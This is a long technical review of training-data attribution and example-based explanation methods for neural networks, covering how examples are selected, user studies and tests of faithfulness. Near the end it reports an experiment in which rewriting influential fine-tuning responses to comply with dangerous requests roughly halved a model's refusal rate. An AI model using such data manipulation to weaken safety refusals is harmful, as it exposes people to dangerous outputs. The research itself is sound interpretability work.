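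The formula may explain why the full version struggles. With the RBF kernel, an example's value with itself is $2\gamma D$ plus the squared length of its score, and a wrong label changes only the input gradient in that score. In the small classifier, the point at $x = 2$ has a value of 7.55 with the correct label and 8.32 with the wrong one. The correctly labelled deer at $x = 3$ has a value of 12.3 because the network is more confident about it. A reviewer working down the list would therefore see it before the mislabelled point. This can't be the whole reason, since HD-Explain* includes the same log probabilities. The input gradients may be more informative at the last layer, or larger relative to the log probabilities.

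The examples HD-Explain selects look convincing. It matched a brown frog with other brown frogs, a deer on grass with other deer on grass, and brain scans with scans taken from the same direction. No medical expert assessed the medical ones, and Sarvmaili and colleagues say the examples' clinical meaning needs further study.

HD-Explain selected a training image from outside the predicted class for a bird that the network had misclassified with low confidence. Sarvmaili and colleagues interpret this mismatch as a useful warning of a possible error. They may be right, but if matching examples count as good explanations and mismatched ones as warnings, the pictures alone can't show that the method has failed. Testing their interpretation would require checking whether mismatches predict errors across many test points.

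Sarvmaili and colleagues acknowledge the method's main weakness, its dependence on raw pixels. The top-ranked examples they examined were close matches in colour palette, background colour and object position. Further down the ranking, where the scores had less in common, they suspected that the method was relying on RBF similarity. They also warn that it can select examples from other classes when a prediction is correct but uncertain, and they suggest HD-Explain* for users who want to depend less on raw pixels.

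Following that advice loses part of what set the method apart, because HD-Explain* uses the earlier layers only as a fixed source of features. None of the published tests of either version removes the selected examples and retrains the network. As of late 2026, there also appears to be no independent replication, and no comparison with TRAK or with a simple nearest-neighbour search.

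## Choosing a few examples that a person can read

Like most attribution methods, HD-Explain ends by returning the $k$ training examples with the largest values. Choosing which examples to show is a separate decision from ranking them. A ranking can cover 50,000 photographs, but a person will look at perhaps three or ten. Microsoft's design guidance for example-based explanations lists showing too few or too many examples as a common pitfall, along with using similarity criteria that mean nothing to users.

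Choosing the top $k$ training examples by attribution value has two faults, even if every value is exactly right. The same unusual examples rank first for many different test points, and the examples on one list tend to repeat each other.

### The same outliers on every list

An example's *local influence* is its effect on the prediction being explained, and its *global influence* is its effect on the whole model. Influence functions rank outliers and mislabelled examples high for many test points because these examples have large gradients that shift the parameters a lot, even if mostly in a direction that has little to do with the test point.

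In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) measured how often the same training images appear in explanations of different predictions. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and listed the five most strongly supporting training images for each of 10,000 test images. The 50,000 entries included only 4,869 different images. The network gave these images' labels an average probability of 0.51, so it had trouble fitting many of them.

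Their remedy, RelatIF, limits how much the model as a whole may change. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of training example $z_i$, $g_t$ the gradient at the test point, and $I_{t,i} = g_t^\top H^{-1} g_i$ the influence. The derivation is short:

1. Changing the weight of $z_i$ by $\epsilon$ shifts the parameters by $-\epsilon H^{-1} g_i$ and changes the test loss by $-\epsilon I_{t,i}$.
2. If the shift may be no longer than $\delta$, the largest allowed $\epsilon$ is $\delta / \lVert H^{-1} g_i \rVert$.
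3. The largest possible change in the test loss is then proportional to the size of

$$\frac{I_{t,i}}{\lVert H^{-1} g_i \rVert}.$$

A second version limits the expected squared change in the loss instead of the parameter shift, which gives the score $I_{t,i} / \sqrt{I_{i,i}}$. Both versions rank examples by a cosine, so the ranking depends only on the direction of each example's effect.

Take an outlier with gradient (4, 4), two ordinary training examples, and two test points with gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1). The Hessian is the identity.

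| Training gradient | Influence, first test point | Influence, second test point | RelatIF, first | RelatIF, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| (1, 0.2) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| (0.2, 1) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.98 |

By influence, the outlier comes first for both test points. RelatIF puts a different ordinary example first for each.

On CIFAR-10, the lists from RelatIF contained more than 26,000 different images, and the network gave their labels an average probability above 0.9. The lists also look more sensible. When a network that predicts the language of a surname classified "Vasyukov" as Russian, the most influential training examples were Russian names that it misclassified as Japanese, such as "Nasikan" and "Bakai". RelatIF instead returned names ending in "kov", such as "Gasyukov" and "Tsayukov".

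A retraining test suggests that RelatIF loses little local influence, at least on a simple model. For each of 100 handwritten digits, Barshan and colleagues removed the top supporting example and retrained a logistic regression. The loss on the digit changed by an average of 0.0106 when they removed the top example by influence and 0.0084 when they removed the top example by RelatIF, a difference within the margin of error. Removing the RelatIF example shifted the parameters a tenth as much. Removing the digit's nearest neighbour changed the loss by only 0.0048.

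But sometimes an outlier is what explains the prediction. The fish model has only one parameter, so every shift is either up or down, and dividing a shift by its length leaves only its sign. All five photographs therefore get RelatIF values of the same size, including the mislabelled one that caused the error. Tailor and colleagues show more generally that, in models with a single output, RelatIF cancels the part of the gradient that reflects how badly the model fits an example's label, so the label affects at most the sign.

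In *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) found the same tradeoff in experiments. On photographs of dogs and fish, the five-example lists for two random test images had an average overlap of 0.56 for TracIn, 0.14 for influence functions and 0.03 for RelatIF, where 1 means identical lists. They also planted labelling rules in a set of text messages, for instance by adding 110 messages in French and labelling 88 of them "spam" and 22 "ham". An explanation of why the classifier called a French message spam should list French spam as supporting examples and French ham as opposing ones.

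*AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) reports the share of listed messages to which the planted rule applied. Each cell gives the share for supporting examples, then for opposing examples.

| Method | French messages | Short messages with a question mark | Messages with four digits in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.93 / 0.91 | 0.52 / 0.74 | 0.85 / 0.86 |
| Datamodels | 0.90 / 0.80 | 0.83 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
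| TracIn | 0.22 / 0.30 | 0.29 / 0.38 | 0.37 / 0.31 |
| RelatIF | 0.59 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.10 | 0.31 / 0.15 |
| AIDE | 0.99 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.90 / 0.87 |

RelatIF did badly because it gives less weight to messages that are hard to fit, such as those with contradictory labels. AIDE, the researchers' own method, did best on five of the six measures. This is partly because it favours messages whose internal representations are close to the test message's and filters them by label. A French message's nearest neighbours are probably French, so a plain similarity search might also have done well, but the comparison didn't include one.

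### Lists that repeat themselves

RelatIF assigns a value to each example separately, so it can still return five near-copies. Bhatt, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *DIVINE*, choose a whole set $S$ of $m$ examples by maximising

$$\sum_{i \in S} I_i + \gamma R(S),$$

where $I_i$ is the attribution value of example $i$ from any method that allows adding values up, and $R$ measures variety. They propose three versions of $R$, each based on an RBF kernel $\phi$:

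- *Sum-redundancy* is a constant minus the sum of $\phi(u,v)$ over all pairs in $S$. It penalises examples that resemble each other.
- *Facility location* is the sum, over all training examples $u$, of the largest $\phi(u,v)$ for any $v$ in $S$. It rewards sets in which every training example has a close representative.
- The third version is the objective of MMD-critic.

A greedy search then builds the set. Suppose A has an attribution value of 10, its near-copy A′ has 9.5, and B has 6. A has a similarity of 0.95 to A′ and 0.1 to B. Once A is chosen, the sum-redundancy penalty subtracts $2.9\gamma$ from the set's score for adding A′ and $1.2\gamma$ for adding B, so the search picks B if $\gamma$ is above about 2.1. The model doesn't determine the right $\gamma$. Bhatt and colleagues suggest either giving up a fixed share of the total influence, such as 10 percent, or choosing the $\gamma$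 that spreads the examples furthest apart. For a network trained on clothing images, giving up 10 percent of the influence increased variety by 50 percent.

The added variety can reveal a pattern that the highest-ranked examples don't show. Bhatt and colleagues looked for the students in a law school dataset who contributed most to a model's unequal accuracy for men and women. The eight highest-ranked students had all passed their first year, and seven were men, mostly with low test scores. The eight that DIVINE selected included five women with good grades who had failed. This example concerns the whole model's behaviour. For a single prediction, variety can distract, and one participant in their user study complained that the examples "may include conflicting and uncomparable" items.

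AIDE adds contrast as well as variety. It sorts the training examples for a two-class model into four groups before choosing any:

| | Same label as the prediction | Other label |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes towards the prediction | support | support by contrast |
| Pushes away from it | oppose by contrast | oppose |

Within each group, it keeps only examples with unusually large influence and then picks the set $E$ that maximises

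$$\sum_{z \in E} \big( \alpha \lvert I(z, z_t) \rvert + \beta P(z, z_t) \big) + \gamma D(E),$$

where $P$ is the similarity to the test point in the model's internal representation and $D$ is one minus the average similarity within the set. The groups on display depend on what the user wants. Someone checking a correct prediction sees both kinds of support, someone with an ambiguous case sees support and opposition, and someone investigating an error sees all four groups.

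Nematov and colleagues used the four groups on a photograph of a fish that a network had labelled "dog". The photographs of supporting dogs and opposing fish all included people, while those of fish that supported the prediction by contrast had no people in them. They concluded that the network associated people with dogs, and found other misclassified fish photographs that included people. The contrast makes this hypothesis more specific than one based only on similar dogs. To confirm it, they would also have needed to check how often the network correctly labelled photographs of fish with people.

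The sum in DIVINE and AIDE still treats each example's influence as independent of the others. Tailor and colleagues instead define a value for the set as a whole. They approximate the network with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, whose kernel is the tangent kernel. The uncertainty about the output $f_t$ at the test point then has an entropy $\mathcal{H}$. The *information loss* of a set is the rise in entropy when the set is missing from the training data:

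$$\mathcal{H}[f_t \mid D \setminus S] - \mathcal{H}[f_t \mid D].$$

*Information gain* is how much the entropy of $f_t$ falls when the model is trained only on the set $S$, $\mathcal{H}[f_t] - \mathcal{H}[f_t \mid S]$. In a Gaussian process, it is half the logarithm of a ratio of variances.

The two criteria treat copies in opposite ways. Suppose the test point has two identical copies in the training data and no other training example is relevant to it. With a kernel value of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the variance of $f_t$ is 1 without the copies, 0.091 with one and 0.048 with both. Removing the first copy loses 0.32 units of information, and removing the second loses another 1.20. Training on the first copy gains 1.20 units, and the second adds only 0.32. Once one copy is on the list, adding the other therefore scores highly under information loss, while a search by information gain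 would probably pick a different example. Information loss suits a user who wants to know what the prediction depended on, and information gain suits one who wants a short list without repeats. Tailor and colleagues prove that the two criteria agree when the assumed noise is very large.

At each step, the information-gain search picks the example with the largest $c^2 / (\sigma^2 + v)$, where $c$ is the covariance of the example's output with $f_t$, $v$ is the variance of the example's output, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. Both $c$ and $v$ account for the examples already chosen. Without noise, this is the rule of sequential Bayesian quadrature with a different kernel, and like that method it ignores the sign of $c$. It also ignores the labels, so it can't pick an example for being mislabelled.

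In tests that removed the selected images and retrained the network, these criteria beat the alternatives on clothing images and did about as well as TRAK on CIFAR-10. On a language task, influence functions with EK-FAC did better for small sets. Tailor and colleagues also planted a small pattern in 1 percent of CIFAR-10 training images and changed those images' labels. Information loss retrieved every responsible image among its top 50, information gain retrieved 97 percent, and influence functions retrieved 6 percent. But a plain similarity search on last-layer features retrieved 98.5 percent, so this test can't show that the new criteria add anything to it.

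### Rebuilding the test gradient

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, tested the selection step on its own. They fine-tuned three language models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters (OLMo 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5) on a large set of instructions. They used 86,600 of the training examples as candidate explanations and 1,000 others as test cases. They ranked the candidates with DataInf, which approximates influence functions; LESS, which compares gradients; and BM25, a standard search method based on shared words.

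Their measure, *selection relevance*, shows how well a weighted sum of the selected examples' gradients reproduces the test gradient. It equals the squared length of the test gradient divided by the squared length of the error. They report it in decibels, where 0 dB means the error is as long as the test gradient, and each further 10 dB means a squared error ten times smaller. The weights can't be negative and must sum to one, so that a user can read them as relative importance.

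They also proposed a selection method based on facility location. DIVINE's sum-redundancy can favour outliers, because outliers resemble nothing else on the list. Facility location gives less credit to an isolated example, which represents only itself. From the 100 highest-ranked candidates, the method repeatedly adds the example $j$ with the largest

$$\frac{(\Delta_j + 1)^{\lambda}}{c_j^{\,1-\lambda}},$$

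where $\Delta_j$ is the improvement in facility location from adding $j$, and $c_j$ is a cost that is lower for more influential examples. With $\lambda = 0$ this is the usual top $k$, and with $\lambda = 1$ only coverage counts. Take A, A′ and B from before, now with costs of 1, 2 and 3, and a list that already contains A. Adding A′ improves the coverage of these three examples by 0.05, and adding B improves it by 0.9. The method picks A′ at $\lambda = 0.25$ and B at $\lambda = 0.5$.

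The table gives the selection relevance, in decibels, of ten examples, averaged over the three models. "Most influential" means the largest attribution values regardless of sign.

| Selection | DataInf | LESS | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential | −22.87 | −22.28 | 22.24 |
| Most helpful | −21.52 | −21.81 | – |
| Most influential, with DIVINE | −17.31 | −19.63 | 23.77 |
| Most influential, with facility location ($\lambda = 0.5$) | −20.26 | −20.21 | 30.00 |
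| Random | −2.57 | −2.57 | −2.57 |
| Least influential | −0.14 | −0.14 | −1.01 |

By this measure, the examples at the top of an influence ranking explain a prediction far worse than random ones do, and the least influential examples explain it best. Facility location helps, but still does much worse than random choice. Schoenegger and Roth defend the ranking by arguing that removing the least influential examples is the least likely to change the prediction, but that is equally true of removing any example unrelated to the prediction.

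Much of this result probably comes from the rule that the weights sum to one. Without it, all the weights could be zero, and no selection could score below 0 dB. With it, a list of examples with long gradients produces a large error even if they point in the right direction. For a list with a single example:

| Gradient of the selected example | Selection relevance |
|---|---|
| same direction as the test gradient, ten times as long | −19.1 dB |
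| at right angles to it, equally long | −3.0 dB |
| at right angles to it, a tenth as long | −0.04 dB |

The first example is perfectly aligned with the test case and gets the worst result. The last is irrelevant and gets almost exactly 0 dB, like the least influential examples in the experiment. Schoenegger and Roth say that they normalised gradients before taking inner products, but the lengths must still have differed when they calculated selection relevance. If all the gradients were equally long, the error could be at most twice as long as the test gradient, so the result could not fall below −6 dB. A list at −22 dB must contain at least one gradient more than 11 times as long as the test gradient. So the low scores partly reflect the first fault of top-$k$ lists, which is that they include examples with long gradients, but examples with hardly any gradient get better scores. Schoenegger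 and Roth report that other constraints on the weights led to similar rankings in preliminary experiments, but they give only statistics of the weights from those experiments.

The result for word overlap is harder to dismiss because, at 22 dB, the squared error is less than 1 percent of the test gradient's squared length. An irrelevant example can't get an error that small just by having a short gradient. The search probably found near-copies of the test case or prompts written from the same template.

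To check the measure, Schoenegger and Roth trained each model for one more step on the selected examples and recorded whether its original output became more likely than after a step on random examples. The correlation with selection relevance was only 0.09 over all selections but 0.58 among those above 0 dB, and they conclude that high relevance predicts support for the output. However, the 0.58 pools the three ranking methods. Above 0 dB, the correlation on each of the three models was about 0.5 for word overlap, but between −0.06 and −0.42 for DataInf and LESS. The check therefore supports the measure only for texts that share words with the test case. Even for those texts, it measures the effect of another training step, and Schoenegger and Roth acknowledge that the texts may have had little or no influence during the original training.

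### What people make of the examples

Even when a training photograph is well chosen, a reader can't tell from it alone which part mattered. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) addresses this by marking the relevant region. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) presents an interface that shows a heart recording next to its nearest neighbours and lets the user edit the recording to see how the model's output changes.

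In an early pilot study of whether examples help people, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo tested MMD-critic on dog photographs. The pilot had four participants and four conditions with 21 questions each, according to the 2017 slides on their paper. Participants saw six groups of photographs and had to assign a new photograph to one of them as fast as possible. Depending on the condition, the groups showed all the raw images, a random sample, prototypes alone, or prototypes with criticisms. Participants did better with criticisms than with prototypes alone, but four people are too few to establish this, and no condition combined prototypes with randomly chosen criticisms.

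Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, ran a similar task online and collected 1,600 valid answers. Each participant saw six images from each of six classes and assigned a new image to one class, so guessing would be right 17 percent of the time. They compared MMD-critic with two other ways of choosing examples. One used the network's confidence, and the other used an attack that alters an image step by step to fool the network. Images that still had not fooled the network after ten steps served as prototypes, and images that fooled it after one step served as criticisms.

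| Selection | Prototypes only | Prototypes and criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to attack | 55.0% | 57.1% |
| MMD-critic | 53.2% | 50.6% |
| Network's confidence | 52.4% | 49.4% |
| Random images | 49.8% | – |

Adding criticisms lowered the result for two of the three methods in Stock and Cisse's table, although they write that it always helps. None of the differences is large enough to be sure of. Random images did nearly as well as the best method, which led by 7.3 points. That lead is only about 1.6 times its own standard error, because each percentage has a standard error of about 3.2 points. Both studies measured how well people recognised a class, which is a different skill from understanding why a model made one prediction.

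Bhatt and colleagues tested whether a few examples help people understand a model. They showed 20 people a few points from a two-dimensional dataset, coloured by the model's predictions, and asked them to draw the boundary between the classes. The cosine similarity between the drawn boundary and the true one was 0.99 with ten points from DIVINE, 0.39 with the ten most influential points, and 0.33 with random points. This is good evidence that variety helps people picture a whole model, though only for a straight boundary in two dimensions.

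Another 20 people saw lists of training examples for a network trained on clothing images. They rated the network's trustworthiness from 1 to 5, giving it an average of 4.1 after seeing ten examples from DIVINE and 2.6 after seeing the ten most influential. Both lists came from the same network, so the difference in ratings doesn't reflect a difference in reliability. When asked which method best explained one misclassified image, ten people chose DIVINE, six chose RelatIF and four chose plain influence. The study didn't check whether the preferred examples had caused the error.

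In the study of AIDE, 33 volunteers, from master's students to professors, rated its explanations for a correct, a wrong and an ambiguous prediction. All agreed that contrast improved their understanding, and about two thirds found the "oppose by contrast" group useful. The researchers didn't compare AIDE with other methods because they thought participants would guess which one they were supposed to prefer, so the ratings can't show that AIDE explains better than a simpler list. The researchers also didn't test whether participants could predict what the model would do.

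Larger studies suggest that the effect depends on which examples people see. In *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019) studied 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a game in which a network guesses what someone is drawing. When the network failed to recognize a drawing, some users saw typical training drawings of the intended object, and others saw similar drawings from other classes. The typical drawings made users feel that they understood the system better and raised their opinion of its ability. The drawings from other classes didn't always have these effects, possibly because they exposed the network's limits. In *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020) studied 33 people in person and found that examples improved the decisions they made with a classifier,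 but could create misplaced trust when the display was hard to understand.

*Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) reports two experiments, with 349 people in total, in which participants judged a network's classifications with or without similar cases as explanations. In both experiments, people who saw the cases considered the network's mistakes more correct than people who didn't. Someone who sees a misread digit next to training digits that look like it may decide that the network's answer was reasonable.

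## Whether the selected examples faithfully explain the prediction

People tend to accept an explanation when the examples look like the test point and have the predicted label. Such an explanation is *plausible*, but it is *faithful* only if it agrees with what produced the prediction. A list of examples can have either quality without the other. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) also distinguishes explanations that make sense to a user from those that accurately reflect the model.

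### Three claims about the same list

Someone who calls a list of training examples faithful could be making any of three claims:

- *Cause*: a model trained without these examples would have predicted something else.
- *Local behaviour*: the examples show how the finished model's output changes when the test point changes slightly.
- *Computation*: the steps from input to output use these examples, or at least the features they share with the test point.

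The fish model shows how much these can differ. It multiplies a fish's length by 1.3, so it predicts 1.95 for a length of 1.5. The mislabelled fish of length 7 causes that low prediction, but seeing its photograph doesn't help anyone work out that the model would predict 2.6 for a fish of length 2. The two most similar photographs, with lengths 1 and 3 and labels 2 and 6, would lead them to guess 4. The computation uses only the number 1.3, which training derived from all five photographs.

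| Method | What it can claim | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effects, influence functions, MAGIC | cause | the estimate is accurate for this network |
| Datamodels, TRAK | cause, on average over many trained networks | the examples' effects roughly add up |
| TracIn, gradient similarity | the effect of training steps on an example | the steps are small |
| Representer points | computation, in the last layer | training used the penalty and converged |
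| Wrapper Boxes | computation, from features to label | the wrapper makes the decision |
| Feature similarity, HD-Explain | the model processes two inputs in similar ways | – |
| Pixel similarity, MMD prototypes | none of the three | – |

No method in the table has a tested claim about local behaviour. HD-Explain has the most direct argument for such a claim, because its kernel compares how the output at each of the two points responds to small changes in the pixels.

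Su and colleagues define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. They measure it by *completeness*, the extent to which the explanation lists every training example that supported the decision. Their wrappers can produce a complete list, but it is often too long to read, and cutting it to three examples makes it incomplete.

### Removing the examples and retraining

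The most direct test of the first claim is to remove the selected examples, retrain, and see whether the prediction flips. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* describes the usual form, the *brittleness test*, which counts how many of the highest-ranked examples someone has to remove before that happens. A careful version would go as follows:

1. Rank the training examples by how strongly they support the prediction.
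2. Remove the top $k$, train several networks from different seeds, and record how many still make the prediction.
3. Increase $k$ until most of them don't.
4. Do the same with randomly chosen examples of the same class, as a control.

If removing the selected examples reliably flips the prediction and the control doesn't, those examples as a group were a cause of the prediction, whichever method found them. If the flip took 200 removals, it provides little evidence about the top three examples. A failure to flip is only weak evidence that the removed examples didn't matter, because near-copies of them may still be in the training set.

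The seeds in the second step matter most for borderline predictions. If networks trained on all the data predict "deer" in 70 percent of runs, retraining once on the same data will appear to flip a "deer" prediction 30 percent of the time. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar problem when searching for wrong labels. They mislabelled a tenth of two tiny training sets, drew 50 trained models, and ranked the examples by their influence on themselves. The share of wrong labels near the top varied widely between models, so a comparison of methods on one model can give a different result on another.

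A complementary test is to train on the selected examples *alone* and check whether the model makes the same prediction. This test handles duplicates well. If two identical photographs each suffice for a prediction, removing one changes nothing, but training on either one reproduces the prediction. If a prediction needs two complementary sources, removing either one changes it, but training on only one doesn't reproduce it. The fish model shows why the test is hard to pass. The mislabelled photograph caused the error by pulling the prediction down from 3 to 1.95. Trained on that photograph alone, the model would predict 0.86, because it would lack the other four photographs, which kept the prediction from falling further.

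A deep network trained from scratch on five photographs would hardly recognise anything, so its failure to reproduce a prediction would be weak evidence against those examples. *Training Deep Models to be Explained with Fewer Examples* (2021) uses an easier test, which builds a second model from a small number of training examples and measures how often that model predicts the same class as the original network. High agreement shows that the examples are enough to imitate the network's outputs on the test data, but not that the network learned those outputs from them.

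### Randomising the weights or the labels

The random-weights test that Hanawa and colleagues propose comes from research on feature attribution. If a method uses the model, randomizing the network's parameters should produce a ranking unrelated to the original. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a second check, in which the attribution should change when the network is trained on shuffled labels. It calls both checks necessary for an explanation but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative.

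A method can be right about cause without passing the weight check. Datamodel values come from thousands of separately trained networks, so randomising the weights of the network being explained leaves the values for a given output unchanged. They would fail the check while correctly predicting the effect of retraining. The label check suits them better because it changes what every network learns.

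*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* provides experimental evidence that attribution values can predict the effects of retraining without describing the finished model's reasoning. Some values predicted these effects even though they were computed before training. Using only networks with random parameters, TRAK, influence functions and TracIn did better than chance, while representer points performed close to chance. With the language model GPT-2, attribution values computed before fine-tuning had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.182 for the fine-tuned model, and values computed afterwards had 0.161. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that even an untrained model's gradients point in directions that reduce the loss. The paper also warns that the LDS can't be used to evaluate an attribution for one specific trained network.

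The same paper trained stand-in networks to copy a target network's outputs. Their outputs got closer to the target's, but their attribution values for the training data hardly improved. Two models can therefore have similar outputs but different attribution values, so matching outputs are poor evidence about the first claim.

### Same class and same subclass

Besides checking the class of the top training example, Hanawa and colleagues check whether it belongs to the right *subclass*. For the subclass test, they merged a dataset's classes at random into two large ones, trained a network on the merged labels, and looked up the original class of the top example. They ran all three tests on images, text and tables, with 500 test points in each of ten repetitions. These are average success rates for 7 of their 14 measures:

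| Measure | Random weights | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, cosine | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Last-layer features, cosine | passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Features of all layers, cosine | failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| RelatIF | passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Gradients, inner product | passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Pixels or other raw inputs, distance | failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Influence functions | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |

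Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine similarity of gradients, the only measure that did well on all three tests. They state that the class tests measure plausibility. They justify using these tests by arguing that people stop trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, and that an explanation such as "this is a cat because a similar image was a dog" looks like a mistake even when the prediction is right.

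The class test, which requires the top-ranked example to share the predicted class, is reasonable for choosing examples that users will accept, but it can penalise a correct causal explanation. Koh and Liang found that some training images of dogs helped a network recognise a fish. A method that ranked one of those images first would fail the test, even if removing that image from the training set changed the prediction more than removing any fish image.

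The near-perfect class result for the gradient cosine also follows largely from arithmetic. For logistic regression, Hanawa and colleagues show that this cosine is the cosine between the two inputs multiplied by the cosine between the two lists of prediction errors. If a model gives the right class a probability of 0.9 and two other classes 0.05 each, a deer has errors of (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05) and an antelope has (0.05, −0.1, 0.05). The cosine between these errors is −0.5, while for two deer it is 1. An untrained model that gives each class a probability of one third produces the same two values. The labels alone separate the classes, so this test can't show what the network has learned. The subclass test is harder to pass this way, and the errors alone did no better than chance on it.

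### A search that ignores the model

Searching for the training images with the closest pixels is a good way to check tests of faithfulness, because the search returns the same list for any model. Its results often look convincing, and it would find the original of a slightly altered copy nearly every time, so success on either measure doesn't show that a method explains a particular model's prediction.

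| Test | Result for a pixel search |
|---|---|
| Same class | 0.615, well above influence functions |
| Same subclass | 0.644, fifth of the 14 measures |
| Retraining a digit classifier without the top example | 45 percent of the loss change from the most influential example |
| Random weights | fails, with a rank correlation of exactly 1 |
| Shuffled labels | fails for the same reason |

Only the last two tests clearly show that choosing the nearest neighbours fails to explain the prediction faithfully. This approach partly succeeds on the removal test, which Barshan and colleagues ran on logistic regression, because training images close to a test point often do affect the prediction. A method therefore has to beat the nearest neighbours as well as random examples on a removal test.

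A small change makes the pixel search much harder to detect. Suppose the search ranks all the training images with the predicted label first, by pixel distance, and then ranks the rest the same way. It now passes the class test every time. With two equally large classes, a random network will agree with the trained one on about half of the test points. The correlation between the rankings for the two networks is 1 where they agree and about −0.5 where they disagree, which averages 0.25. This average would correctly suggest that the method depends on the model, but it does so only through the predicted label.

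Showing that the improved pixel search is unfaithful requires two well-trained models that give the same answer for different reasons. Koh and Liang's support vector machine and Inception network both recognised the same fish, but very different training images were behind the two predictions. The improved pixel search would return the same list for both models.

### Planting the cause

Another approach is to build a dataset in which the cause of some predictions is known. Nematov and colleagues, for example, planted labelling rules in text messages. This test is valid only if the model learned the rules, which one can check after training.

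Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues (2024), in *quanda*, collected this kind of test and others in a software toolkit. They sort the tests into three groups: comparison with retraining, usefulness for a practical task, and sanity checks such as random weights. To demonstrate the toolkit, they altered Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, in several ways:

- They put a yellow box on a fifth of the pomegranate images, which gives the network a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label without being part of the object.
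- They added 200 sketches of pandas and labelled them "basketball".
- They merged all the breeds of dog into one class and all the kinds of cat into another.
- In a separate copy of the data, they gave 30 percent of the images wrong labels.

They then fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on each version and compared representer points, influence functions, TracIn, TRAK and random values. The panda sketches are a clever test because nothing else in the data connects a drawing of a panda with "basketball". When the network labels a new panda sketch "basketball", the 200 training sketches must be responsible as a group.

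A planted cause is often easy to see. In quanda's *Benchmarks Tutorial*, the shortcut is a white box of 8 by 8 pixels, placed in the same position on some handwritten zeros. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the box can add as much as 64 to the squared distance between a digit that has it and one that doesn't. A pixel search would probably find the other boxed zeros, but the tutorial doesn't include one among its five methods. The test would be stricter if it included decoys, such as boxed digits that keep their correct label. Those are opposing examples, so only a method that gets the sign right would separate them from the zeros.

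Neither set of results gives a lasting ranking. Bareeva and colleagues present their comparison as an illustration. They note that they ran TRAK with one network, although it needs several, and applied influence functions and TracIn only to the last layer. The tutorial shows how to run the comparison but doesn't identify the best method. For language models, *DATE-LM* found that no method was best on every task and that the results depended on how each task was set up. Hanawa and colleagues' recommendation therefore still holds for what they tested, choosing similar examples that look reasonable, but it has done less well in tests that change the training data.

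### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

An experiment from September 2026 applied several interventions to the same influential examples. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* fine-tuned four open language models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, to follow instructions. The behaviour to attribute was *abstention*, declining to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. Influence functions with EK-FAC ranked the training examples by their effect on 300 such questions. The researchers took the 2.5 percent of the data with the most positive values ("helpful" for abstention), and an equally large set with the most negative ("harmful"). They then did one of three things:

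1. They deleted the examples.
2. They doubled the examples' weight.
3. They kept each instruction but replaced the response with one that abstained, or with one that answered.

They retrained from the same starting model each time, with the data in the same order, and repeated every intervention on random examples.

Influence functions mostly failed to predict the effects of deleting and upweighting training examples, which are the effects they are supposed to predict. The effects were small, varied from model to model, and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern either. Rewriting responses worked much better. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which three of the models abstained after the researchers replaced responses with abstentions.

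| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Helpful examples rewritten | Harmful examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 0.354 | 0.385 | 0.430 | 0.490 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.475 | 0.476 | 0.561 | 0.632 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.420 | 0.475 | 0.628 | 0.493 |

So the ranking did find examples that matter in some way, but even if rewriting them has a strong effect, that doesn't show that the original examples caused the behaviour. Suppose the longest fish had its correct label, 14. The model would fit all five photographs perfectly with $\theta = 2$, and deleting the longest fish would change nothing. Rewriting its label to 4 would still pull $\theta$ down to 1.3. Rewriting measures how much a model can learn from a new label on that example. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* makes the same point, and says that its rewriting results shouldn't be read as a test of what influence functions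 predict.

The results for a second behaviour, refusing dangerous requests, were similar. OLMo2-7B scored 0.841 on the safety benchmark HarmBench with the original data. Doubling the weight of the examples predicted to strengthen refusal lowered the score to 0.816, and doubling the weight of those predicted to weaken it raised the score to 0.863. These differences may be noise, but they don't support the predictions. Rewriting the responses in the examples predicted to strengthen refusal, so that they complied with the requests, lowered the score to 0.416, compared with 0.631 when random examples were rewritten. On another benchmark, WJB-Harmful, the same rewriting lowered the score from 0.792 to 0.334, but rewriting random examples lowered it almost as much, to 0.346. Much of the effect on that benchmark therefore came from the new responses and not from the choice of examples.

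The researchers also chose examples to rewrite using other methods, including TRAK and the cosine similarity of gradients. None had an effect as large and lasting as influence functions. In Hanawa and colleagues' class tests, the order was reversed, with gradient cosine first and influence functions near the bottom. This reversal is further evidence that those tests measure something other than influence on training.

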